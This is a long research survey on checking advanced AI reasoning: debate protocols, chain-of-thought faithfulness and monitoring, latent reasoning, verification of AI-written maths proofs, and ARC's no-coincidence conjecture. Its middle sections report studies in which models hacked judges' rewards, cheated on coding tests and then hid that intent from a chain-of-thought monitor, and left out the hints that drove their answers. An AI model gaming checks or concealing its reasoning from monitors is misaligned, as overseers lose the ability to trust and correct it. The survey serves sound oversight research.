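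Even the smallest steps can be hard to judge. In one of the honest physics arguments, the judge often had to be at least 99% confident about a step to favour the honest debater, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable. Yet most theorems about debate assume the judge's verdict is correct. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), which studies a person questioning a single AI system, allows for human error, but its guarantees depend on knowing how often a check passes a false claim and how often people carry out the check incorrectly.

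### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues changed the rules so that the honest side doesn't have to find the mistake. In their version, one AI system, the prover, breaks a claim into smaller ones. The other, the estimator, only has to give the probability that each is true. A debate goes like this:

1. The prover answers a yes-or-no question, and the estimator gives the probability that the answer is yes. The prover earns a small reward, which is larger on average if the estimator considers the prover's answer likely.
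2. The prover states whether the estimator's probability is too high, too low or about right. It then breaks the question into subclaims that settle it under a fixed rule, such as "yes if most of them are true".
3. The estimator gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how likely they are to be true together.
4. Under the rule, these imply a new probability for the question. If the new figure differs from the old one in the direction the prover named, the prover wins the difference. If it differs in the other direction, the prover loses it.
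5. The prover picks one subclaim, and steps 2 to 4 repeat with that subclaim as the question.
6. In the last round, a person judges the remaining subclaim. The verdict counts as 1 or 0 and takes the place of the new probability in step 4.

The estimator loses whatever the prover wins. If the estimator first gave a probability of 60% and its figures for the subclaims imply 90%, a prover that chose "too low" wins 0.3 times the stakes for that round. The stakes increase by a factor of ρ each round. An estimator that gives a false probability early on must eventually contradict itself or the person, and it then loses more than it gained because the stakes are higher.

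Suppose the prover defends a false claim with ten subclaims, exactly one of which is false, and neither system can tell which. The estimator gives each subclaim a 90% probability but also reports that exactly one is false, which still implies that the original claim is false. The prover picks a subclaim and bets that 90% is too low. If a person then judges that subclaim, the prover wins 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the other time, for an average of zero. The prover therefore gains nothing from the obfuscated argument, and the estimator doesn't need to find the flaw.

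Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove a guarantee for each side. The guarantee for the prover requires that it can answer every subclaim correctly and that small errors in the subclaims have little effect on the conclusion, a condition called stability. After d rounds of splitting, an honest prover's average payoff is then at least

1/ρᵈ⁺¹,

whatever the estimator does. The guarantee for the estimator is that, against any prover, some estimator can keep the prover's average payoff to at most

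P/ρᵈ⁺¹ + η.

Here P is the proportion of questions that the prover answers correctly, and η is an error that the estimator can reduce with more computing power. If η is small enough, a prover that is right 80% of the time receives about 80% of an honest prover's payoff. Training that maximises the prover's payoff should therefore favour correct answers.

The estimator may need much more computing power than the prover. The paper's upper bound on the estimator's size grows eightfold with each extra subclaim, reaching a factor of about a billion for ten, so the method is meant for arguments that split into only a few parts at a time. The proof also shows only that a good estimator exists, by constructing one whose probabilities are corrected whenever the prover could exploit them. Each correction uses the true answers, which nobody has, so training would have to find such an estimator in some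 other way.

An earlier version of the paper defined stability in a way that caused an error in the main theorem. Three researchers found and fixed the error, and they co-authored the corrected version, dated July 2026.

### Which arguments are stable

An argument is ρ-stable if, for every ε, the conclusion has at most a ρε chance of being wrong when each subclaim has at most an ε chance of being wrong. A lower ρ means a more robust argument.

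| Argument | Papers that must be wrong to overturn it | ρ |
|---|---|---|
| 66 papers support the claim, and a majority is enough | 17 of 66 | 3.9 |
| 50 papers support the claim, and a majority is enough | 1 of 50 | 50 |
| All 99 papers support the claim, and all are necessary | 1 of 99 | 99 |

If the conclusion is false in the first case, someone who checks one of the 66 supporting papers at random has at least a 26% chance of finding a wrong one. In the last case, the chance could be as low as 1%.

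Mathematical proofs are like the last case, because a single wrong step can ruin them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest having a proof assistant check the mathematical parts of an argument, and using debate for claims that rest on many pieces of imperfect evidence. An argument that the diamond in the vault is safe may also have a high ρ, since every way in must be blocked.

An honest prover can lose if its only argument is unstable, because the estimator can doubt many subclaims slightly. The estimator's guarantee doesn't require stability, so the protocol tends to err by rejecting good arguments rather than accepting bad ones.

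In October 2026, Li and colleagues proposed a simpler debate for the same kinds of argument. The prover gives its own answer to each subclaim. If the argument is too sensitive to errors, the challenger can demonstrate this and win. Otherwise, the challenger picks a subclaim at random for the next round, favouring those that matter most to the conclusion. If the claim under debate is false, the challenger has at least a 1/ρ chance of picking a subclaim that the prover has answered wrongly. A debate with d rounds therefore exposes a false claim with probability at least 1/ρᵈ.

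With ρ = 4 and five rounds, each debate has a one in 1,024 chance of exposing a false claim, so about 4,700 debates would expose it 99% of the time. Each debate requires at most one human judgement, whereas checking the whole argument would take about 9.5 billion if each claim splits into 99 subclaims. This guarantee holds for each individual question, unlike those for prover-estimator debate, and the challenger can use the same method against any prover.

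Li and colleagues also proved that no other rules could do much better if human judgement can be used only by asking questions and getting answers. In the same example, the challenger and the judge together need answers to at least about 1,000 of the smallest questions to be right 99% of the time. This supports what Barnes and Christiano suspected in 2020, that if the debaters can't locate a mistake, people can rely only on arguments whose mistakes a well-designed random check would find.

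### Stability and heuristic estimates

ARC wants a heuristic estimate to stay close to the right figure whatever further arguments anyone adds. This condition resembles stability but protects against a different failure. Stability limits the damage from mistakes in the subclaims that the prover has listed. ARC's condition guards against omissions, which can make an estimate badly wrong even if everything in the argument is correct.

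The estimate of how often n and n + 1 are both prime used the correct density of primes but did not account for one of the two numbers always being even. Selective arguments can also skew a heuristic estimator's output even when they contain no mistakes for a challenger to find.

The prover in a debate could add the subclaim that nobody has missed an important connection. But to defend it, the prover would probably have to rule out possible connections one by one. Such an argument would be highly unstable, because a single exception would make the subclaim false.

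The estimator's probabilities are more like ARC's estimates. The errors in these probabilities must be almost uncorrelated with anything the prover can easily work out, which is close to the error orthogonality that ARC wants. Brown-Cohen and colleagues can define this condition precisely because they average over a known distribution of questions. They only need to prove that a suitable estimator exists, whereas ARC, which also tried averaging over known problems, had to find one.

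### Experiments with human and AI judges

Recent experiments are mostly simpler than these protocols and test whether reading a debate helps a judge recognise the right answer. The judge usually sees the whole exchange, so the results don't show whether debate could settle an argument too long for anyone to read.

For *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recruited 507 people for five versions of an experiment on unfamiliar science and technology, such as mirror life. Participants chose between a true and a false statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Each copy had three turns of up to 100 words. In a comparison condition called consultancy, a single copy argued for either the true or the false statement and answered questions. The researchers also tested AI models as judges.

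| Judge | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| People, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| People, consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| GPT-5.2, debate | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B, debate | 72.3% | 47.5% |

The improvement for people was statistically significant, and the percentages are consistent with 38 of 92 people being right before the debate and 53 after it. But this group started ten points below the consultancy group, so it had more room to improve, and 57.6% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Combining several people's judgements, with more weight for confident ones, raised accuracy to 65.3%. Among the AI judges in the table, the change was significant for GPT-5.2 and Gemma but not for Claude.

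Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested debate on 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles from ARC-AGI-2 in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. One AI model proposed an answer and defended it, a critic agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was correct. Debate improved judgement over a defence alone in three of five pairings of models, by 7 to 16 points on a score that weights recognising right and wrong answers equally. It made no significant difference in the other two.

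Debate helped only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the criticism instead of just summarising it. The researchers regard this as a hypothesis because they had only five pairings. A single critique gave almost all the benefit, and further rebuttals made no measurable difference. In the theory, by contrast, the benefit comes from narrowing the dispute over many rounds.

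Neither of these experiments trained the debaters to win. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) did so on maths problems in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They first rewarded a model whenever a weaker model judged its answer to be correct. The model learned to exploit the judge's mistakes, so its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. They then had the same model also play a critic, which received more reward the less often the judge accepted the solution. Peak accuracy rose from 72.6% to 74.7%, and accuracy no longer declined as training continued. Using the correct answers to reward the model gave 77.3%, but debate is meant for problems where those answers aren't available.

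The critic learned to exploit the judge too. In early runs its critiques became much longer, and it won almost every debate because the judge favoured length. Limiting critiques to 150 words prevented this. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably lead to such exploitation unless researchers restrict the debaters. They add that a word limit can keep the critic from explaining a real flaw clearly enough for the judge to understand.

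## Will advanced AI reason in ways people cannot check?

If the reasoning behind an AI system's important decisions stays readable, human understanding may be a good enough standard, because people can read the reasoning and see whether it makes sense. Otherwise, they will have to rely more on other methods, such as formal proofs, debates or heuristic explanations.

There are several reasons people might not understand an AI's reasoning. They may not have read it, because there is too much of it or because a company keeps it private, in which case more readers or better summaries would help. They may also be unable to follow it however hard they try, though a program such as Lean might still be able to check it. If no available procedure can check it, people can judge only the results.

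### Why reasoning may outrun checking

Many language models write out their working before they answer, which researchers call a chain of thought. Developers improve it with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems and a program adjusts the weights to favour whatever led to correct answers. This training rewards readable working only if developers add a separate reward for it.

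*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a model called R1-Zero, which the Chinese company DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning without first showing it worked examples. The model's accuracy on an American school mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71%, but its chains of thought were hard to read and switched between languages.

Text also carries little information from one step to the next. A model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a token chosen from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most 17 bits. Inside the network, the same step involves thousands of numbers. A model that passed those numbers along directly could carry far more, so a developer who wanted the most accuracy for the least computing power might prefer to do without the text.

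The quantity of AI reasoning also makes it hard to check. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, covering 372 groups of related results. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) converts this very roughly to between 1 million and 20 million tokens. A person reading 250 words a minute would need about 50 hours to read a million tokens. Reading the working behind all 372 results would then take ten years of full-time work at the low end and 200 at the high end.

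### Why it may stay readable

A transformer passes each token through a fixed number of layers, which limits how many steps it can take in sequence before it writes a token. For a longer calculation, it has to write down intermediate results and read them back. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argue in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that on hard enough tasks this text serves as working memory, so some of the reasoning has to pass through it.

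Ryan Greenblatt estimated how much models can do without this memory in *Measuring no CoT math time horizon* (2025). He had Claude Opus 4.5 answer maths problems immediately, with no working. It solved half of the problems that take a skilled person about three and a half minutes. He found that this figure had been doubling roughly every nine months. At that rate, it would reach almost an hour in three years.

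Developers can also train models to keep their reasoning readable. When DeepSeek trained R1, the successor to R1-Zero, it added a reward for keeping the model's written reasoning in one language. This made the text easier to read but slightly lowered accuracy. A company in close competition might be reluctant to accept even this small loss, especially if it grew as models improved.

A third reason for optimism is that checking a result is often much easier than finding it. According to HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了*, Alpöge began work on the Riemann Hypothesis in earnest on 6 October 2026 and had a proof on 16 November. The log in Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) shows that one checking program then accepted the proof in 3 minutes and 15 seconds. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*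 reports that OpenAI's Navier–Stokes solution took 88 hours to find and 17 to formalise and verify.

Formalisation can matter more than length in how quickly a proof is checked. On the day Alpöge released his 17 million lines, another mathematician announced a 900-page draft proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, which Alessandro Maria Masullo had written without AI and shared with colleagues months earlier. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* reports that mathematicians were still working through the draft after programs had checked Alpöge's far longer proof.

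Most of what people want AI systems to do cannot be checked by a computer the way a Lean proof can. When a model recommends a medicine or a plan for the vault, people may have to judge its reasoning from the chain of thought, and they may not be able to judge it at all.

### How often the text reveals what drove the answer

A chain of thought is faithful if it reflects what led to the answer. Researchers usually can't see this directly, so in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) added a possible influence on the answer themselves. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured option A. When a model switched to the hinted answer, they checked whether its chain of thought mentioned relying on the hint.

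In tests where models used a hint in the prompt to answer a question, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its chain of thought 25% of the time and DeepSeek's R1 39%. Claude's chains of thought were longer on average when they left out the hint, so the omissions weren't to save space. Further reinforcement learning on correct answers raised the rate at first, but it levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on a harder set.

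A model can also give a false account of an easy calculation. Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One set of features estimated the total while another worked out its last digit. When they asked Haiku how it had got 95, it described the method taught in school, adding the ones and carrying the 1.

Tests with planted hints may exaggerate how often this happens in ordinary use. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) used no hints. They asked models whether X was bigger than Y and, separately, whether Y was bigger than X. Sometimes a model answered "yes" to both and gave a plausible argument each time, so at least one was probably a rationalisation. They found systematic contradictions of this kind in 13% of question pairs for GPT-4o mini, but only 0.37% for R1 and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet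 with its longer reasoning switched on. These figures probably underestimate how often models rationalise, because the test misses rationalisations that happen to be consistent.

The professor's hint is also very easy to use. A model can adopt the answer without any working, so the hint need not appear in its text. Emmons, Jenner and colleagues (2025) tested this explanation in *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors*. When they gave models hints that took several steps of calculation to use, the models almost always worked through the hint in the text. This is reassuring if a dangerous plan is as hard to carry out as a long calculation, but less so if the danger lies in a small bias in many easy decisions.

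### Monitoring, and training against the monitor

In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI studied a case closer to real misbehaviour: a model that was learning to write code and sometimes cheated by making the tests pass without solving the problem. A second, weaker model monitored it. The monitor caught 95% of the cheating the researchers were looking for when it could read the coding model's chain of thought, compared with 60% when it saw only the model's actions.

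The researchers then penalised the model during training whenever the monitor objected to its chain of thought. This removed some of the cheating, but under strong training pressure the model kept cheating and stopped revealing its intentions in its chain of thought. The researchers therefore recommend that developers avoid penalising chains of thought, even if that means tolerating some bad behaviour that training could remove.

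Ordinary reinforcement learning, without such penalties, seems to do less damage. *Monitoring Monitorability*, a later OpenAI study (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2025), defined monitorability as how well a monitor can predict properties of a model's behaviour, and measured it with 13 evaluations. It found that longer chains of thought were generally easier to monitor, and that reinforcement learning at the scale OpenAI was then using didn't make monitorability much worse. It also found that a developer could sometimes replace a model with a smaller one that thinks for longer and get similar performance and better monitorability, though this takes more computing.

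Some models drift into text that people can't read. Arun Jose (2025) compared 14 models in *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*. Most of those trained by reinforcement learning, except the Claude models, produced some illegible passages before a readable answer. Legibility was worse on harder questions, and AI monitors also struggled with the illegible passages.

When Jose made a model answer using only the legible parts of its reasoning, its accuracy fell by 53%, which suggests that the illegible parts helped it answer correctly. But when he had models answer the same question many times, the less legible attempts were no more accurate than the others, so some of the illegible text may be a harmless leftover of training.

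All of these figures are for models from 2025 or earlier, and developers have since changed how they train models. The figures show that the readability of a model's reasoning varies with the task and the training, so we can't assume that a new model's reasoning will be readable.

### When reasoning moves into internal activations

A developer could also have a model reason without writing text. *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (2024), by Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues at Meta, describes a method for this called Coconut. Normally, a model turns its final layer of activity into a token, then takes that token as its next input. Coconut feeds the activity itself back in, so there is no word to read. The researchers trained a version of GPT-2 on both kinds of reasoning.

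| Method | Maths accuracy | Maths tokens or steps | Logic accuracy | Logic tokens or steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No working | 16.5% | 2.2 | 76.7% | 8.2 |
| Written chain of thought | 42.9% | 25.0 | 77.5% | 49.4 |
| Coconut | 34.1% | 8.2 | 97.0% | 14.2 |

On the grade-school maths problems, Coconut was less accurate than written reasoning but needed a third as many steps. On the logic puzzles, which require searching through many possible connections, it was far more accurate and also needed fewer steps. Hao and colleagues think one internal state can represent several possible next steps at once, whereas a written sentence commits the model to one.

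Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025) tried another design at a larger scale in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*. Their 3.5-billion-parameter model can run the same block of layers repeatedly before producing each word. More repetitions improved its answers on some reasoning tasks, but its written output does not show what happened during them. This weakens the argument that hard tasks require written steps, because that argument holds only if the number of layers is fixed.

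People may still be able to interpret some internal reasoning. Hao and colleagues studied a problem whose answer was 3 × 3 × 60. When they translated the model's first internal state into the nearest tokens, the most likely ones included 180 and 9, the two possible intermediate products. A large model's internal states could be much harder to translate, as the partial results on Haiku suggest. If such a model reasoned internally instead of in text, people would have to rely on activity they can only partly decode rather than on text that is sometimes misleading.

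### OpenAI's manuscripts as a test case

The October manuscripts are a useful test because mathematics has an unusually good checking procedure. Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026) reports that, by OpenAI's own count, 300 of the 719 manuscripts left after early withdrawals (about 42%) had Lean proofs of their main results.

A Lean file doesn't always prove what the paper claims. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London explained in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) that if an AI system wrote the code, readers first need to check that the formal statement is right, the code compiles, it proves that statement, and the proof is valid. By 12 November nobody had systematically made these checks for OpenAI's release.

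In a passage that theHigherGeometer (2026) reposted on Mastodon, Buzzard counted 290 theorems with Lean code and found that in around 38 cases the code didn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to settle Lech's multiplicity conjecture, which has been open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary from the paper. Buzzard called the corollary an impressive achievement in itself and pointed out that OpenAI had never claimed the code did more.

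For the Riemann proof, people also took precautions against faults in the checkers. Lean's kernel had recently had a bug that could let a false proof through. The Lean and Mathlib communities used several checkers, including two that come with a formal proof that they can't accept a false proof, assuming standard set theory. They also ran the checks on an exported copy of the proof, so that any malicious code in the original files couldn't interfere. Sutherland ran his own checks with Claude Code, a tool made by the company whose model had helped find the proof, but he published the files and instructions so that anyone could repeat the checks.

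The first errors in OpenAI's release came to light within a day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error in one paper led OpenAI to withdraw it and two others that depended on it. None of the three had a Lean proof. OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts to repair proofs or correct claims or citations. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI found the sign error in an internal audit, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts.

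The three withdrawals out of 722 count only the fatal errors that someone had found, so the true error rate may be higher. OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it judged significant. If one attempt in a hundred had ended in a convincing but wrong proof, there could be 40 such proofs among the 372 groups of results, or more than one in ten. This is one reason to want more information about the failures, which the mathematician Andrew Sutherland has asked OpenAI to publish.

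At least one of the most striking results has held up. The model's 199-page paper contains the claim that the zeta function, which is closely tied to the primes, has no zeros with a real part above 7/8. The Riemann Hypothesis implies this, because it says all the relevant zeros have a real part of exactly 1/2. Leech and colleagues note that the result came with a Lean proof that someone outside OpenAI had replicated, and that the result's formal statement is only nine lines long. Six weeks later, Alpöge's proof confirmed the conclusion by a separate route, although this doesn't show that every step in the 199 pages is right.

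The paper on Hilbert's tenth problem for fractions claims that no algorithm can decide, for every equation of a certain kind, whether it has a solution. Its proof relies on two other new results from the same release. On 10 October, Leech and colleagues described both as unconfirmed. An expert could check all 62 pages of the main paper and still be wrong about its conclusion if either of those results is false.

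By late November, more than half of the proofs still had not been checked in Lean. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that Sutherland expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but expects some of the proofs to contain errors that may be serious. It also reports that Buzzard looked through 30 manuscripts in his own field and thought seven were relevant, and that only one of those seven had a formal check. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* notes that the independent advisory group OpenAI consulted about the release has not endorsed the findings.

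### Unread, too hard to follow, or impossible to check

The manuscripts show that AI systems now produce reasoning faster than people read it. Álvaro Lozano-Robledo, a mathematician at the University of Connecticut, found it overwhelming just to go through the abstracts. Some of the reasoning isn't available to read, because OpenAI released summaries of how the model reached its results for only ten of them.

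There is less evidence that people couldn't follow the reasoning if they made the effort. In The Conversation, Melissa Lee of Monash University wrote that a colleague couldn't understand the paper on one of his favourite problems. But Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the manuscripts AI slop, so part of the difficulty may be bad writing, which a better writer or a better model could fix.

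OpenAI's later work on Yang–Mills theory, the mathematics behind much of particle physics, is a harder case. In October 2026 the company announced a proof that the theory exists in a precise mathematical sense. A committee of five physicists accepted it on 10 November after checking that a million lines of Lean code matched the problem. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* quotes the committee as saying they "do not claim to fully understand" the 1,147-page written version.

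Even so, the proof builds on techniques that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. Edward Witten, who helped write the official statement of the problem, thinks ten people like Balaban would have solved it by the 1990s. Within hours of the Lean code's release, other groups were using AI agents to write their own explanations of it. This and the rapid shortening of the Riemann proof suggest that people may come to understand such proofs in months or years. Nobody has shown that they will, but failing to follow a proof for a few weeks is weak evidence that it is beyond human understanding.

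The Yang–Mills case also shows that a successful check can leave open how much a theorem means. Peter Woit of Columbia University argues in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* (2026) that the model proved only a weak form of existence, which the official problem explicitly excludes as a solution unless other techniques establish further properties. He does not dispute the logic of the code there, but objects that the theorem means less than OpenAI's announcement implied.

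People can try to check the unformalised proofs by putting them into Lean, so none of these mathematical results is an example of reasoning that no available procedure could check. The work may be tedious, and a model may fail to do it for some of the proofs. The best candidates come from outside mathematics, where there is no theorem to verify and a model's text may omit what influenced its answer.

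Chen and colleagues could tell that a hint had changed a model's answer because they had added the hint themselves and could run the model again without it. Someone using a model for real work can test any influence they suspect in the same way, such as a client's name or the order of the options. But they can't test for an influence nobody has thought of, and a chain of thought that doesn't mention it gives no clue where to look.

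## Does every surprising behaviour have an explanation?

An algorithm can't use an explanation that doesn't exist, so ARC's plan depends on a belief about mathematics. ARC expects that whenever a system does something that would be extremely unlikely by chance, some structure is responsible and can be described fairly briefly. A trained network is a mathematical object that predicts its training data far better than a network with random weights would. ARC's belief implies that there is a reason for this, but if that belief is wrong, some networks may work for no reason that a person or an algorithm could ever state.

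### Coincidences in mathematics

Mathematicians often speak of evidence confirming a conjecture without proving it, as Franklin notes in *Bayesian perspectives on mathematical practice* (2020). In *What Makes Mathematicians Believe Unproved Mathematical Statements* (2023), Timothy Gowers explains their confidence largely through what he calls the no-coincidence principle: if an apparently outrageous coincidence happens in mathematics, there is a reason for it.

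For example, (√2 + 1)³⁰ is within about three trillionths of a whole number. Adding (√2 − 1)³⁰ to it gives exactly a whole number, because every term containing √2 cancels when we multiply out both powers. The gap is therefore (√2 − 1)³⁰, which is tiny because √2 − 1 is only about 0.41. Another of Gowers's examples, e raised to the power π√163, is even closer to a whole number, and explaining why takes some advanced number theory.

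Gowers also uses the principle in the other direction, to explain why mathematicians are so sure that no digit of π is more common than the others, even though they can't rule out that every digit from some point on is a 0 or a 1. He argues that any such bias would need a reason, and that almost every kind of reason he can imagine would produce a visible bias within the first million digits. People have calculated trillions of digits and found no such bias. On his account, when mathematicians say π is "almost certainly" unbiased, they mean that there is almost certainly no reason for a bias.

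The no-coincidence principle complements the presumption of independence that Tao and ARC use, because it implies that if the presumption fails badly, it fails for a reason.

A heuristic argument and numerical evidence together support Goldbach's conjecture, which says that every even number above 4 is the sum of two odd primes. If we assume the primes are random apart from simple divisibility rules, we can estimate how many such sums each even number has. Even multiples of 3 should have about twice as many as other even numbers, on average. For example, 98 has three and 102 has eight. The true counts match these estimates so closely that Gowers sees virtually no room for doubt. In the same paper, he gave the Riemann Hypothesis at least a 90% chance of being true, partly because a counterexample would require a very unexpected bias in the primes.

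But people can also fail to imagine a reason that exists. The bunkbed conjecture, from 1985, is about a network and an identical copy stacked above it, with some vertical posts joining the two. The conjecture is that if we delete links at random, a point is at least as likely to stay connected to another point on its own level as to that point's copy on the other level. Gladkov, Pak and Zimin (2025), in *The bunkbed conjecture is false*, call this "intuitively obvious" and refute it with a network of 7,222 points. This doesn't contradict the no-coincidence principle, because they built their network to break the conjecture, but it does show that being unable to think of a reason is weaker evidence than it feels that there isn't one.

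Gowers applies his principle only to statements that are natural enough, and much of his paper is about what "natural" means. ARC can't rely on mathematicians' taste in this way, because few statements about a neural network's weights would seem natural to anyone.

### A version for random circuits

It is hard to argue about a principle that leaves "coincidence" and "reason" undefined, so in the Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025), Eric Neyman proposed a precise version for one kind of circuit.

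The circuits are reversible, meaning different inputs always give different outputs. Each takes and returns 3n bits. Neyman suggests making a random circuit from n² layers of n gates. Each gate receives three randomly assigned bits and applies a random one of the 40,320 reversible rules for three bits.

A circuit C has the property P if no input that ends in n zeros gives an output that also ends in n zeros. Theorists conjecture that deep random circuits of this kind are very hard to tell from a random shuffling of all the possible inputs. If we treat them as one, each of the 2²ⁿ inputs that end in n zeros has a 2⁻ⁿ chance of giving an output that does too. The probability that none of them does is roughly

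(1 − 2⁻ⁿ)^(2²ⁿ) ≈ e^(−2ⁿ).

For n = 20, about 1.1 trillion inputs end in 20 zeros, and we should expect about a million of their outputs to do the same. The chance that none do is one in a number about 455,000 digits long. The number of circuits of this size has fewer than 70,000 digits, so we shouldn't expect even one of them to have P by luck.

Yet some circuits do have P. One simply flips every bit, so an input that ends in zeros gives an output that ends in ones. The conjecture is that every circuit with P has some structure of this sort, though perhaps far more complicated, and that a short piece of advice can point it out. Formally, it says that there is an algorithm V, the verifier, which receives a circuit C and a string of advice π and either accepts or rejects. V must run in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the circuit.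 It must also meet two conditions:

1. For every circuit C that has P, there is some advice π, of a length polynomial in the size of C, that makes V accept.
2. For 99% of random reversible circuits, no advice makes V accept.

ARC's first attempt at a conjecture used ordinary circuits and the property of always outputting 1, like the circuit in the surprise accounting example. The attempt failed for two reasons. First, many kinds of random circuit give the same output for every input, so the property isn't surprising. Second, V could try a few inputs and accept if the outputs were all 1, without using the advice. Testing doesn't help with P, because even in a typical random circuit only about one in 2ⁿ of the relevant inputs is a counterexample.

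### Why a reason is enough

The conditions allow V to accept some circuits that don't have P. Suppose a circuit leaves the first n bits alone and scrambles the other 2n. Whether an input breaks P depends only on those 2n bits. If the last n are zeros, the other n can take 2ⁿ values, each with a 2⁻ⁿ chance of breaking P. On average, one of these values breaks P, and the chance that none does is about 1/e, or 37%.

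V has to accept the 37% of these circuits that have P, and the fact that the first n bits never change may be the only reason anyone can give. The other 63% also never change those bits, so V would presumably accept them too. This is allowed because such circuits are an extremely small share of all random circuits.

If V had to reject every circuit without P, as a proof checker must reject every false claim, the conjecture would be equivalent to a famous claim in complexity theory, NP = coNP. A yes-or-no question is in NP if every "yes" answer has a short certificate that a program can check quickly. It is in coNP if the same is true of every "no" answer. For the question "does this circuit have P?", a single input that breaks P certifies a "no". A "yes" is a claim about 2²ⁿ inputs, and nobody knows a general method for giving it a short certificate. Most theorists, and ARC's own researchers,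 think no such method exists.

If NP ≠ coNP and ARC's conjecture are both true, a program can't always quickly check that a circuit has P, even with the best possible advice, but it can always check that a circuit with P has some unusual feature that might give it P.

This makes the conjecture easier to believe, but it also makes V's acceptance weaker evidence that a circuit has P. In the example above, a circuit that V accepted would be more likely to lack P than to have it. Neyman also admits that the advice some verifiers need might not describe the circuit's structure in any natural sense. He thinks the conjecture is more likely to be true for an unsatisfying reason than to be false for an unsatisfying reason. Even a proof of the conjecture, then, wouldn't show that ARC can find the kind of explanation it wants.

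### The evidence so far

ARC tried the idea on triangles in random networks before turning to circuits. Hilton describes a network with three groups of n points, where each pair of points from different groups is linked with probability about 1/√n. With 10,000 points in each group, the network should have about a million triangles, give or take a few thousand. If it has far more than ten million, a verifier with the right advice can recognise that the network is unusual faster than it could count the triangles. This version of the principle is true, and two other researchers extended it to polygons and to permanents. But ARC concluded that these settings were too simple for the result to be interesting.

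That fits the prediction in *refuting NCP*, a set of personal notes on early versions of the conjecture. The notes suggest that the principle should hold for many compressible systems for "dumb reasons" but fail in general.

ARC's researchers have also sampled from the small reversible circuits that have P. In the comments on *A computational no-coincidence principle*, they report that the structure responsible for P was obvious at a glance. They don't know whether this remains true for large circuits, where the structure could be far more complicated.

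Nobody appears to have published a proof or a refutation of the conjecture. The main later result comes from *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, which shows that, with an extra assumption, the conjecture implies a stronger version. In that version, V rejects any chosen share below 100% of the random circuits without P, rather than just 99%, though V may need much more time as the share approaches 100%. Hilton finds the stronger version plausible but sees no particular reason to accept the extra assumption. The post's author leans towards thinking the original conjecture is false.

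Either answer would be hard to prove. If NP and coNP were equal, a suitable verifier would exist, so refuting the conjecture would require proving that they differ. That would settle the P versus NP problem, which has been open since the 1970s. Neyman suspects that the conjecture, if true, can't be proved from the standard axioms of mathematics. A proof would probably have to rule out that some circuit has property P by luck, and he expects that this can't be done, however unlikely such luck is.

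Reversible circuits are also very different from neural networks. One commenter suggested stating the conjecture directly for transformers, with low average error at predicting text as the surprising property. I doubt this version would be useful, because a verifier could probably estimate the average error without any advice by running the network on a few samples. ARC's first attempt had the same flaw. A better version might use a property that sampling can't detect, such as never producing a certain rare output.

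### The Hadamard conjecture

The most awkward case for the informal principle comes from ordinary mathematics. A Hadamard matrix is a square grid of +1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half of their places. These four rows form one of size 4:

+ + + +
+ − + −
+ + − −
+ − − +

Above size 2, a Hadamard matrix can exist only if its size is a multiple of 4. The Hadamard conjecture is that one exists for every multiple of 4. Mathematicians overwhelmingly expect this to be true but haven't proved it.

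The presumption of independence is no help here. There are 2¹⁴⁴ ways to fill a grid of size 12. Two random rows of 12 agree in exactly half of their places with probability 0.2256, and there are 66 pairs of rows. If we treat the pairs as independent, we should expect

2¹⁴⁴ × 0.2256⁶⁶ ≈ 5

There are in fact about 2 × 10¹⁹ Hadamard matrices of size 12. The same calculation predicts that there are almost certainly none of size 16, and its predictions get steadily worse for larger sizes.

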